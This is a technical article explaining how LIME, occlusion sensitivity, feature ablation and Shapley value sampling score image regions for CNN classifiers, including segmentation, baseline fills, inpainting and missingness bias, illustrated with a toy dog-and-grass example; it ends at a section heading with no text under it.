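# LIME, occlusion sensitivity, feature ablation and Shapley value sampling on CNN image classifiers

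## How does hiding parts of an image explain a CNN's prediction?

LIME, occlusion sensitivity, feature ablation and Shapley value sampling explain a single prediction of an image classifier. They hide parts of the image, run the classifier on the altered copies, and use the changes in its output to give each part a score. A part gets a high score if hiding it lowers the output. The scores help a user check, for example, whether a classifier that labels a photo "dog" relies on the dog or on the lawn behind it.

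The classifiers in question are usually convolutional neural networks (CNNs). Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the standard design. Each convolutional layer slides small learned filters over the output of the layer before it, sets negative responses to zero, and often keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. The last layers combine what remains into one raw number per class, the logit z. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

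p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million labelled photos in 1,000 classes, so the network outputs 1,000 probabilities for each image.

An explanation covers one of these outputs at a time, usually the one for the network's top-ranked class. A region's score measures how much that region raised (positive) or lowered (negative) the chosen output. The score applies only to this image and this class, so a high score for a patch of grass in one photo doesn't show that the network relies on grass in general.

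In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) trace the reasoning behind hiding parts of an image to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which you remove one circumstance, keep the rest the same, and attribute any change in the result to the one you removed. They count 26 published explanation methods that work this way.

### What black-box access leaves out

The four methods are model-agnostic, which means they use only the classifier's outputs for the images it is given. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) require this partly so that the same tool will work on future classifiers. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that occlusion even works on a commercial model that users can reach only through an online server.

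The methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. They don't use the activations of the inner layers or the gradients, the derivatives of the output with respect to each pixel, which can be computed in one backward pass if the network's internals are accessible. Zeiler and Fergus did look inside the network while they covered parts of their test images. For a photo of a car, they found that the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, while the class probability depended most on the wheel. A black-box method can show that the prediction depends on the wheel, but it can't detect the network's strong internal response to the text.

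One benefit of hiding parts of the image is that two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores, however differently their layers are built. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) note in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that every removal-based method has this property automatically, while some other attribution methods lack it.

### Why single pixels are poor units

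Hiding a single pixel usually changes a CNN's output very little, because neighbouring pixels carry almost the same information. Samek and colleagues note that many small pixel-wise effects can still add up to a large effect on the output, so measuring pixels one at a time is likely to miss their combined effect. It would also produce 50,176 scores for a standard 224 × 224 input, too many for a reader to use. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that nobody can comprehend a prediction from hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even when they can inspect each weight.

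The methods work on segments, which are groups of pixels shown or hidden as one unit. A segment can be a square or a superpixel, a cluster of similar neighbouring pixels. Using segments limits what an explanation can represent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole image, so no pattern of present and absent superpixels can represent it.

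### The common procedure

Covert and colleagues break every removal method into three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results as scores. For an image classifier, this gives five steps.

1. Divide the image into n segments.
2. Choose a set of masks. A mask is a list of n zeros and ones, where 1 shows a segment and 0 hides it.
3. For each mask, replace the pixels of the hidden segments with a baseline, such as a fixed colour, a blur or inpainted content.
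4. Run each masked image through the classifier and record the output for the explained class. Each such run is one model call.
5. Compute a score for every segment from the masks and the recorded outputs.

A single function describes steps 3 and 4. Let x be the image, b the baseline, S a set of segments, and f_c the classifier's output for class c. The value function is

v(S) = f_c(x on the segments in S, b everywhere else)

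or in words, the model's output for the explained class when only the segments in S are showing. The name comes from cooperative game theory, where v(S) is the payoff that a group S of players can secure together. Covert and colleagues set two conditions for functions of this kind. With every segment showing, v must equal the classifier's ordinary output, and v(S) must not depend on what the hidden pixels contained.

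With n segments there are 2ⁿ possible sets S. For 50 segments that is about 10¹⁵, far too many to run, so step 2 has to choose only some of them. The four methods differ mainly in this choice and in step 5.

We can compare the methods on a small invented example. An image has four segments. Segments 1, 2 and 3 each show a dog, and segment 4 shows grass. The explained class is "dog", and the classifier's output v(S) is 0.8 if at least one dog is visible, plus 0.1 if the grass is visible. Of the 16 possible masks, seven give 0.9 (including the full image), seven give 0.8, one (grass alone) gives 0.1, and one (everything hidden) gives 0. No real network is this tidy, but the example includes a difficulty common in real images, redundancy, because any one dog raises the output as much as all three together.

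### Probability, logit or log probability

The second of the three choices is which number to use as the "output for the explained class". It could be the probability p, its logarithm, the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)), or the raw logit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit. Ribeiro and colleagues use the probability. Covert and colleagues allow either the output itself or a simple function of it, such as the log-odds.

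These aren't interchangeable. Here is the dog image on three of the scales, with natural logarithms:

| Visible | Probability | Log probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Grass only | 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| At least one dog, no grass | 0.8 | −0.22 | 1.39 |
| At least one dog and grass | 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

Take the step from "grass only" to "dog and grass", and compare it with the step from "dog, no grass" to "dog and grass". On the probability scale the first step is 8 times as large as the second. On the log probability scale it is about 19 times as large, and on the log-odds scale about 5 times. The classifier is the same throughout. Additivity goes as well: grass adds 0.1 to the probability whether or not a dog is showing, but on the logarithmic scales it adds a modest amount to a visible dog and an infinite amount to a blank image. (A real softmax never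 outputs an exact zero, so in practice the step would be very large and not infinite.)

The raw logit is missing from the table because the probabilities don't determine it. Adding the same amount t to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(t), so the probabilities don't change. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this fact in an attack that modifies a network without changing its probabilities. When the explanation uses logits, the heatmap that should locate a football changes. The demonstration used Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, but the same algebra applies to hiding segments. If t varied from one masked image to the next, the differences between the images' logits would change while every probability stayed the same. Log-odds would not change, because they depend only on differences between the logits of a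 single image.

A class's logit also doesn't reflect competition from other classes. Samek and colleagues explain the class "passenger car" for an image that also contains a locomotive. Both vehicles count in favour of the class when they explain the unnormalised score, but the locomotive counts against it when they explain the log-odds, because it is evidence for a rival class. Their method works backwards through the layers, but the reversal comes from the choice of output, so a method that hides the locomotive should show it too.

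The trouble with probabilities is that they flatten out near 0 and 1. Suppose that hiding a segment lowers the log-odds by 3. If they started at 10, the probability falls by less than 0.001. If they started at 1, it falls by about 0.61. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017)

 
works through a related case for DeepLIFT, a method whose contributions must add up to the change in the output. In that paper's example, the network adds two inputs and passes the sum through a sigmoid, the two-class form of softmax. Inputs of 50 and 0 get contributions of 0.5 and 0. Inputs of 100 and 100 get 0.25 each, so an input that pushes the logit twice as hard ends up with half the credit.

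Experiments haven't settled which output is best. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that switching from probability to logit worsened its method's benchmark score in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods of the same family, which integrate gradients along a path, did better on logits. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for probabilities because equally well-trained networks may have very different logits, and found little difference in preliminary tests between probabilities and their logarithms. All three studies concern methods that rely on gradients or inner layers, so they are weak evidence about hiding segments. The arithmetic in the table holds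 for any method and is reason enough to state which output a set of scores explains and to avoid comparing scores for different outputs. In the dog example, v(S) is a probability.

### The four methods and their origins

Given v(S), each method takes one sentence to describe.

- Feature ablation hides each segment once, with all the others showing, and takes the fall in the output as that segment's score.
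- Occlusion sensitivity does the same with a patch that slides across the image in regular steps, and maps the fall at each position.
- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) draws random masks that hide many segments at once, fits a linear model to the outputs with more weight on masks close to the full image, and uses the coefficients as scores.
- Shapley value sampling draws random orders of the segments, reveals them one by one in each order, and averages the change in the output at the moment when each segment appears.

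Occlusion sensitivity comes from Zeiler and Fergus, who wanted to know whether their network located the object or just used its surroundings. They moved a grey square over test images and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

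Feature ablation applies the same idea to segments of any shape. The classifier stays fixed, and the score applies to one image. Covert and colleagues use the same name for a different procedure, which trains a new model without the feature and measures the loss over a whole dataset.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016 for text as well as images, with words in the role that superpixels play in a picture.

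Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953 as a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used it to explain single predictions. In their first version, from 2009, they trained a separate model for every subset of features, as Covert and colleagues recount, while in the 2010 version they used one model and averaged over random values for the missing features. Sarpong and Commey credit them with the sampling approximation that avoids evaluating every subset. Applying the method to images with a fixed baseline is a later adaptation.

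Lin and colleagues put the family into one formula. The score of segment i is a weighted sum of outputs,

score_i = Σ_S A_i(S) · v(S)

and the methods differ in the weights A. For feature ablation only two weights differ from zero: +1 for the full image and −1 for the image without segment i. For exact Shapley values every one of the 2ⁿ sets has a non-zero weight, and sampling approximates that sum. LIME's weights have no single form, since they depend on how the user sets up the masks, the weighting and the regression.

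## How is the image divided, and what replaces a hidden segment?

All four methods start from the outputs v(S), which depend on how the image is divided into segments and what replaces the pixels of a hidden segment. The choice of replacement usually has the larger effect.

### Dividing the image

The simplest division is a regular grid. Squares of 16 × 16 pixels divide a 224 × 224 image into 196 segments. The borders are in the same places for every image, so one can run through a dog's face, and a single square can contain half an ear and some lawn. Superpixel algorithms avoid much of this by placing borders where the colour changes.

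SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) is a variant of k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. In SLIC, as *gSLICr* (2015) explains, each pixel is a point with five coordinates, three for its colour and two for its position. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, set out the steps:

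1. Choose the number of segments k. In an image of N pixels, place k centres on a grid with spacing g = √(N/k). For a 224 × 224 image and k = 50, g is about 32 pixels.
2. Move each centre to the point in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood where the colour changes least, so that it doesn't sit on an edge.
3. Assign each pixel to the nearest centre, searching only a window of 2g × 2g around each centre.
4. Move each centre to the mean colour and position of its pixels. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the centres barely move.
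5. Attach any stray, disconnected pixels to a neighbouring segment.

The small search window keeps the running time proportional to the number of pixels, as *A comprehensive review and new taxonomy on superpixel segmentation* (2024) notes. "Nearest" in step 3 refers to a distance that mixes colour and position:

D = √(d_c² + m² · (d_s / g)²)

Here d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels, and m is a setting called compactness. With m = 10, moving a pixel one grid step away from a centre counts as much as changing its colour by 10 units. Raising m gives position more weight, so the segments become closer to even squares and follow colour edges less closely. *Automated Linear-Time Detection and Quality Assessment of Superpixels* (2017) gives the range as 1 to 40, with 10 as the default.

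Quickshift, the default in LIME's original software, estimates how densely other pixels surround each pixel in colour and position, then links the pixel to its nearest neighbour with a higher density. The links form trees that lead up to local peaks of density, which is why people call the method mode seeking. Quickshift drops links longer than a set maximum, and each remaining tree becomes a segment. It uses no cluster centres and does not let the user set the number of segments. The two main settings are the kernel size, which fixes the scale of the density estimate, and the maximum link length. Raising either tends to give fewer and larger segments. The number of segments matters for LIME because its linear model has one coefficient per segment. *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation* (2022) points out that this number cannot be known in advance, and derives a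 rule for adjusting both settings to the size of the image.

A segmentation model such as Segment Anything, a neural network from 2023, outlines whole objects and their parts, so the number of segments depends on the scene. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) had to select images for which the methods gave similar counts, about 75 segments, to compare Segment Anything's masks fairly with squares and SLIC.

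| Method | Number of segments | Size | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | Exactly as set | Equal | Squares |
| SLIC | Close to k | Similar | Near-square to irregular, depending on m |
| Quickshift | Unknown until it has run | Uneven | Irregular, along colour edges |
| Segment Anything | Depends on the scene | Very uneven | Outlines of objects and parts |

Other superpixel algorithms exist, and LIME marked quite different areas of the same blood-smear images when Schallner and colleagues swapped one for another.

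### Filling the hole

A CNN needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so a hidden segment has to be replaced with other pixels. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) list black, random colours, noise and blur among the common choices, and see no clear justification for any of them.

The argument for black is that zero times any weight is zero, so a zero input should be neutral. Jain and colleagues reply that the choice is still arbitrary if only part of the image is black, or if the network's layers add constants. "Zero" is also ambiguous, because many classifiers subtract the dataset's mean colour from an image before processing it. A zero inserted before that step is black, while a zero inserted after it is the dataset mean, which for ImageNet is a grey. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) observes that zero in a thermal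 band of a satellite image has no physical meaning.

LIME by default fills a hidden segment with the segment's own mean colour. Both this fill and blur break the condition from Covert and colleagues that v(S) must not depend on what the hidden pixels contained. A patch of even green lawn, for example, barely changes under the default fill. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) show a photo of the ImageNet class "band-aid" in which LIME failed to rank the plaster first with any of the eight plain fills they tried, including black, the mean colour of the whole image and the mean colour of the neighbouring segments. In their view, LIME works poorly if the fill is close to the original colour or if the segment's outline gives away its content.

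Blurring a segment leaves much of its information in the image. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) cut the bird out of 1,000 photos and filled the hole in four ways in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. The table shows how often an Inception-v3 classifier still named the right species with each fill.

| Fill | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (original photo) | 92.3% |
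| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generative inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring 2,000 images from edge to edge still left the target class with an average probability of 0.32. But the table doesn't prove that noise is the best fill. A classifier can fail because the bird is gone or because the noise confuses it, and the accuracy figure is the same in both cases.

The remaining baselines use real or realistic content. One copies the corresponding pixels from a random training image. Classical inpainting extends the surrounding colours into the hidden segment by a fixed rule, while generative inpainting fills it using a neural network trained to complete photos. The studies below use DeepFill, the newer LaMa, and diffusion models, which build up an image by removing noise in many small steps.

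### Missingness bias

A photo with grey holes is unlike anything in the usual training set, so a network's output on it can be erratic. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a grey patch over part of a freight car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out the background while leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003, which, taken at face value, would mean that the background matters more than the car.

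Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for the part of a change in the classifier's output that comes from the fill itself. They blacked out 16 × 16 squares in ImageNet photos and ran them through a ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. With half of each image hidden, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photo with black squares on a regular grid somewhat resembles.

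The loss of content can't fully explain these changes. Predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues hid the least salient squares first, and by the time a quarter of the image was hidden, most of the new labels were unrelated to the original ones. Results were similar when they used the dataset's mean colour or random colours instead of black, SLIC superpixels instead of squares, or other CNNs. Very large squares and blurring both reduced the bias, though blurring leaves some information in the hidden region. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports similar failures when pixels under random masks were deleted, blurred or replaced with the mean colour, with most of the content left in place.

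Missingness bias also affects the explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the top segments for each pair of colours. The lists agreed little more than random lists would. Agarwal and Nguyen found that about 20.5% of 100,000 masked images from LIME runs with a grey fill got one of just three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom).

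In the dog image from the first section, the invented classifier outputs 0.8 when dog 1 is showing and the other three segments are hidden. Suppose a real network outputs only 0.3 here, because the three grey areas shift its prediction towards "crossword". Feature ablation never uses this mask, since it hides one segment at a time. LIME and Shapley value sampling do use such masks, and would attribute part of the missing 0.5 to the other segments only because showing them removes some grey.

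Training can remove much of the bias. Jain and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on images with half the squares blacked out, and its predictions were far more robust to masking. But the scores then explain the new network instead of the one the user asked about. Vision transformers offer a cleaner solution because they process an image as separate patches and can run without the hidden ones, which a CNN cannot do.

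### How much of the prediction survives

Blücher and colleagues measure the effect of these choices with a score called R-OMS ("reference out-of-model-scope"). They hide the segments one after another in random order, record the probability of the originally predicted class at every step, and average over the steps and over many orders. A high score means that this probability stays high as segments are hidden. Because the order is random, the score depends on the segments, the baseline and the classifier, but not on any explanation method.

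In the dog example, the average output is 0.9 with all four segments visible, 0.875 with three, 0.85 with two, 0.625 with one and 0 with none. The mean of these five values is 0.65. A baseline that confused the classifier would lower the middle values.

The study tested five baselines: the dataset mean, pixels from a random training image, a single colour drawn from the image itself, classical inpainting and a diffusion model. It also varied the number of segments (from 10 to 500), their shape and the classifier. The score varied by 0.188 with the baseline, 0.074 with the number of segments, 0.055 with the classifier and 0.037 with the shape. These figures are interquartile ranges, the spread of the middle half of the results, and they depend on which options the study included. The classifier figure comes from only five setups. Still, the baseline figure is about two and a half times the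 next largest.

The diffusion model consistently preserved the most. Pixels from other training images did badly, even though they came from real photos, because they add evidence for whatever the other photo shows. The classifier then receives an image containing, for example, part of a dog and part of a lorry.

**Large and small segments.** Plain fills preserved more of the prediction when the segments were large, while both kinds of inpainting did better with small ones. If half of a 224 × 224 image is hidden using 10 segments, five areas of roughly 70 × 70 pixels disappear and five stay intact, so whole heads and wheels can survive. With 500 segments, the same half disappears as 250 holes of about 10 × 10 pixels. Plain fills then leave small fragments with many artificial edges, and missingness bias is strongest. Small holes are easy to inpaint because every missing pixel has visible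 pixels nearby. A hole 70 pixels wide may have contained a complete object, so the inpainter has to generate new content that fits the rest of the image.

Masks from Segment Anything, which follow object outlines, raised the score for all three plain fills. Part of that gain comes from leaked information, because a grey area in the exact outline of a dog is still evidence for the class "dog". With inpainting, the same masks lowered the score, since object-shaped holes are hard to blend into their surroundings. Blücher and colleagues conclude that Segment Anything is generally not worth the extra computation for this purpose.

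Blücher and colleagues also compared two ResNet-50s that had been trained differently. The standard version lost confidence quickly when constant colours covered the segments. The other, from the timm software library, stayed confident in the right class even under heavy occlusion. Its training had included elaborate image alterations, and they infer that it had learned to ignore uninformative patches. This fits what Jain and colleagues found when they trained on images with blacked-out squares. Whether grey is neutral therefore depends on the network, and a person can't judge it by looking at the masked image.

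However, a "baseline" that left the image untouched would get the best survival score, so a high score can mean either that the fill does no harm or that it removes nothing. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) therefore separately measured how much information a fill removes, judged by the fall in the logits, and how far it moves the image from the training data, judged by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's own features. Among the existing baselines they tested, those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. They also gave the network images consisting only of the baseline. These should leave it undecided between classes, but with most baselines it still confidently predicted particular classes.

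Integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, also needs a baseline, and finding a neutral one has been just as difficult. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) cites a comparison of zero, noise, blur and other images in which none was best.

### Generative fills in occlusion and LIME

Agarwal and Nguyen were early to build an inpainter into these methods. They replaced the grey fill in occlusion sensitivity and LIME with the output of DeepFill and changed nothing else. They tested both versions of each method on 2,000 ImageNet photos. In one test, they drew a box around the high-scoring area and counted an error if it overlapped too little with the box that human annotators had drawn around the object. With DeepFill, the error rate fell from 41.9% to 38.95% for occlusion and from 28.05% to 26.55% for LIME. These gains are small, and the test assumes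 that the classifier relies on the object.

When a patch of 53 × 53 pixels lay entirely outside the object's box, filling it with grey changed the probability by 0.09 on average, while inpainting it changed the probability by 0.04. The grey fill made the area around objects seem more important than it was, and inpainting removed about half of this false importance.

Lindl and colleagues repeated the idea with LaMa instead of DeepFill. Segment borders rarely match object borders, so a few pixels of the hidden object often stay visible around the hole. In a photo of rose hips, this rim was enough for LaMa to paint the rose hips back in, and the classifier stayed confident. When they widened the hole by 8 pixels on every side, LaMa painted background and the confidence dropped. However, the wider hole also hides a strip of the neighbouring segments, so the segments are no longer fully separate.

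Lindl and colleagues also used the Fréchet inception distance to check how realistic the fills are. It compares the features that a network computes for real and altered images, and lower is better. On LIME's masks, LaMa scored 6.7, the plain mean-colour fill 30.5, and DeepFill 56.5. By this measure DeepFill, the inpainter that Agarwal and Nguyen used, gave less natural images than the mean-colour fill, at least in the version that Lindl and colleagues tested. That makes it harder to attribute the earlier gains to realism.

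The two studies also disagree about stability. Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME's maps were more consistent between sets of random masks with DeepFill than with grey. Lindl and colleagues measured how well the ranking of the top ten segments agreed over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. They got 0.889 for ordinary LIME, which fills each hidden segment with its own mean colour, 0.852 with LaMa and 0.723 with DeepFill. The different plain fills may explain some of the disagreement, since mean colour disturbs the image less than grey. Lindl and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that an inpainter fills the same segment differently depending on which other segments are hidden.

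To evaluate the explanations, Lindl and colleagues used a metric that gives a better score for a smaller crop around the high-scoring area, if the classifier still recognises it. On 100 images, LaMa scored better than the plain fill at every hole width they tried, with a best average of −1.82 against −1.63 (lower is better). This advantage is modest, because scores vary far more than that from image to image. LaMa also increased the time per explanation from 4.4 seconds to about 12.

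Diffusion models need even more computation. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that plain fills have limited value in fields where the altered image must be plausible. According to Lindl and colleagues, its method combines refined Segment Anything masks with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to remove objects or background from drone photos, but the computation required limits how far it can scale.

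### Does an inpainter bring in its own assumptions?

Picard and colleagues think inpainting is unsuitable for some of the most important cases. Suppose a classifier labels a photo "husky" because of the snow. If you hide the snow, the inpainter fills the gap with snow again, so the output hardly changes and the snow gets a low score. If you hide the dog, the inpainter adds more snow. The user wanted to find out whether the classifier relies on the background, but inpainting has hidden that reliance.

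Part of the answer is that the two kinds of fill ask different questions. Blücher and colleagues describe the ideal inpainter as one that draws the hidden pixels X from everything that could plausibly be there, given the visible ones. The value function is then an average over those possibilities:

v(S) = E[ f_c(x on S, X elsewhere) | x on S ]

By this definition, the low score for snow isn't a mistake, because the rest of the picture already implied the snow. Replacing the snow with a plain fill tests what the classifier does without it, even if the resulting image looks odd. Someone checking whether the classifier relies on a shortcut needs the plain fill.

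The objection is stronger for real inpainters, which aren't ideal. Their fill depends on their training photos, so the scores reflect both the inpainter and the classifier. LaMa was trained on photos of places and faces, while the classifier in Lindl and colleagues' tests was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The problem gets worse as more of the image is hidden. When Agarwal and Nguyen had DeepFill reconstruct the background of bird photos from the bird alone, it added feathers and beaks to the background. Feature ablation rarely hides that much of the image, but Shapley value sampling starts every order with all segments hidden, so the inpainter has no visible pixels to work from.

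Grey is still not a neutral fill, as the two ResNet-50s show. Blücher and colleagues also reported one result in favour of diffusion. On a vision transformer, diffusion preserved about as much of the prediction as leaving out the hidden patches, which involves no fill.

Picard and colleagues propose a separate baseline for each network. They optimise an image until the activations that feed the network's last layer are close to zero, while keeping the image's overall mix of coarse and fine detail similar to that of the dataset's average image. This baseline balanced removing information with staying close to the training data better than existing fills did. However, it requires access to the network's inner layers, so a user who has only inputs and outputs cannot use it. That user can still score the same image with several plain colours and with an inpainter. If the snow scores high with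 every colour and low only with the inpainter, a shortcut is a more likely explanation than an effect of one particular colour.

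## What do feature ablation and occlusion sensitivity measure?

Feature ablation and occlusion sensitivity both hide one region at a time and take the fall in the output as its score. Write N for the set of all segments and N \ {i} for all of them except segment i. The single-removal score is

score_i = v(N) − v(N \ {i})

The two methods differ in the shapes they hide and in how they turn the results into a map.

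### Feature ablation on a segment map

Feature ablation needs a segment map, a grid the size of the image with one integer per pixel. Pixels with the same integer form a segment. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the full image through the classifier and record v(N).
2. Copy the image and replace the pixels of one segment with the baseline.
3. Run the copy and subtract its output from v(N).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other segment, each time starting from the full image.
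5. Give every pixel the score of its segment.

The *Feature Ablation* page in the manual for Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods, specifies step 5. The resulting map has one value throughout each segment and changes abruptly at the borders.

Captum's tutorial *Feature Ablation to Inspect ResNet Decisions* applies the method to a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50. The photo shows three bottles and two TV monitors and comes from PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset with annotated outlines of the objects in each picture. The network's top label is "wine bottle", with a probability of only 0.125. The outlines serve as the segment map and give four segments: the bottles, the monitors, the background, and the narrow borders around the objects. The tutorial computes scores for the predicted class and then for "monitor".

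| Segment | Score for "wine bottle" | Score for "monitor" |
|---|---|---|
| Bottles | Highest | Clearly negative |
| Monitors | Slightly negative | Highest |
| Background | Small | None |
| Borders | Small | Slightly negative |

The ablation code works on logits, so the negative scores can't come from competition between classes in the softmax. Hiding the bottles raised the logit for "monitor" itself. The tutorial attributes this to the monitors standing out as the main object once the bottles are gone. Missingness bias is another possible cause.

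As a check, the tutorial blacks out the bottles and the borders together and classifies the result. The top label becomes "desktop computer" at 0.109, and "monitor" comes fifth at 0.073. This is consistent with the bottles' high score for "wine bottle". It is weaker evidence that hiding the bottles raises the probability of "monitor", because the tutorial doesn't give that probability for the original photo. The check also fills the hidden regions with black, whereas the ablation used the mean colour of ImageNet.

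The segment map puts all three bottles in one segment, so hiding that segment removes every bottle at once. If each bottle had its own segment, hiding one would leave the other two visible, and all three scores might be far lower.

### Sliding a patch across the image

Occlusion sensitivity covers part of the image with a patch of fixed size and doesn't need a segment map. The patch starts in one corner and moves from left to right and top to bottom in equal steps, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes. The length of a step is called the stride. At each position, you run the classifier on the partly covered image and record the output. Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square, which Zhou and colleagues later replaced with a patch of random pixel values.

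Zeiler and Fergus mapped the probability itself, so low values mark the important areas. In the lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input*, Fleuret instead subtracts the output with the occluding patch from the output without it, which gives the patch's single-removal score. Both maps show the same pattern with high and low values swapped.

Zeiler and Fergus also mapped the top label at each occluder position, which shows what the classifier predicts when it loses the evidence for its first choice. For their photo of an Afghan hound, the label changed to "ice lolly" at some positions. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) treats this confusion as a sign that the prediction needs further investigation. It may be, but missingness bias can also change the label, so it would be sensible to repeat the test with another fill first.

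Captum's version of occlusion places the first patch in the corner of the image. If the last patch in a row or column would extend past the edge, the code trims it at the edge. The stride can't be larger than the patch, because the patch would then skip some pixels. With a patch of 50 × 50 pixels and a stride of 20, the defaults for *SlidingWindowStack* in another library, xaitk-saliency, Captum's rule gives ten positions along each side of a 224 × 224 image, or 100 in all. The positions along each side start at pixels 0, 20, 40 and so on up to 180, so the last patch in each row is only 44 pixels wide.

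**From patches to pixels.** When the stride is smaller than the patch, neighbouring positions overlap, and most pixels lie under several patches. Captum gives each pixel the average result of all the patches that covered it. Let R_p be the set of positions at which the patch covers pixel p, and d_r the fall in the output at position r. Then

score(p) = (1 / |R_p|) · Σ_{r in R_p} d_r

With the settings above, four to nine patches cover a pixel near the middle of the image, but only one patch determines the score of a corner pixel.

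Averaging the scores of overlapping patches blurs the map. Suppose the output falls by 0.6 whenever the patch covers one tiny spot, and no other part of the image matters. With a 50-pixel patch and a stride of 1, the spot scores 0.6, because every patch that covered it caused the full drop. A pixel 25 pixels to the side scores 0.3, because only half of the patches that covered it also covered the spot. The score reaches zero 50 pixels away. Lawn next to a dog's face can therefore get a high score even when the lawn has no effect on the output. Reducing the stride makes the map smoother but no sharper, because the patch size limits the detail.

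A smaller patch gives a sharper map but may hide too little. If it covers one of a dog's eyes, the other eye, the nose and the ears are still visible, and the output may hardly change. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* recommends occlusion for images because pixels in a rectangular region are usually highly correlated, which is a reason to hide them together. No single patch size suits every image, because the evidence in a photo can be as small as a logo or as large as a lorry. Comparing the maps from a small and a large patch can reveal evidence that one of them misses.

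### When occlusion equals ablation

In Captum's code, occlusion is a subclass of feature ablation that uses a moving patch instead of a segment map. The two methods give identical scores if the stride equals the patch size in both directions and they use the same baseline and output. Each pixel then lies under only one patch, so no averaging is needed. For example, a 16 × 16 patch with a stride of 16 gives the same scores as feature ablation on the grid of 196 squares from the previous section. If the patches don't fit the image exactly, the scores still match as long as the segment map has the same cut-off pieces along the edges.

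When the stride is smaller than the patch, feature ablation and occlusion sensitivity generally give different results whatever segment map you use. A segment map puts each pixel in one segment, while overlapping patches hide the same pixel several times with different neighbours. Occlusion sensitivity averages the results for each pixel, so a pixel's score may not match the result of any single test. If one patch lowers the output by 0.8 and another has no effect, a pixel under both scores 0.4, although neither patch lowered the output by 0.4.

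The methods also differ whenever the segments are superpixels or object outlines. But the literature uses their names inconsistently, so you can't infer from a method's name which regions a study hid. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* uses "occlusion sensitivity analysis" for superpixels as well as squares. Captum's *Multimodal Image Segment Attribution*, a tutorial on models that take both images and text, runs feature ablation on a regular grid and on outlines from Segment Anything 2.

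### When one dog is enough

Removing one region at a time misses the dogs' contribution in the dog image. The output for the full image is 0.9. Hiding any one dog leaves the other two visible, so the output stays at 0.9 and each dog scores 0. Hiding the grass lowers the output to 0.8, so the grass scores 0.1.

The grass therefore ranks first, although the dogs account for 0.8 of the 0.9. A user checking whether the classifier relies on the dogs or the grass would get the wrong answer. The four scores also add up to only 0.1. Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time may give near-zero scores to a whole group of correlated features that matter collectively.

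A larger patch can solve the problem. If it covers all three dogs and leaves the grass visible, the output falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the patch scores 0.8. A patch that covers only two dogs still scores 0. Putting all the dogs in one segment, as the tutorial did with its bottles, also works. The dogs then score 0.8 and the grass 0.1, which adds up to the full 0.9. But a patch can only cover all the dogs if they are close together, and an algorithm that segments by colour won't necessarily group three separate animals.

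Hiding segments in pairs wouldn't help either, since the third dog keeps the output at 0.9. To detect that three segments are interchangeable, you have to hide all three at once. An image with 50 segments has 19,600 possible groups of three, and you don't know in advance how large the group is.

### When all three dogs are needed

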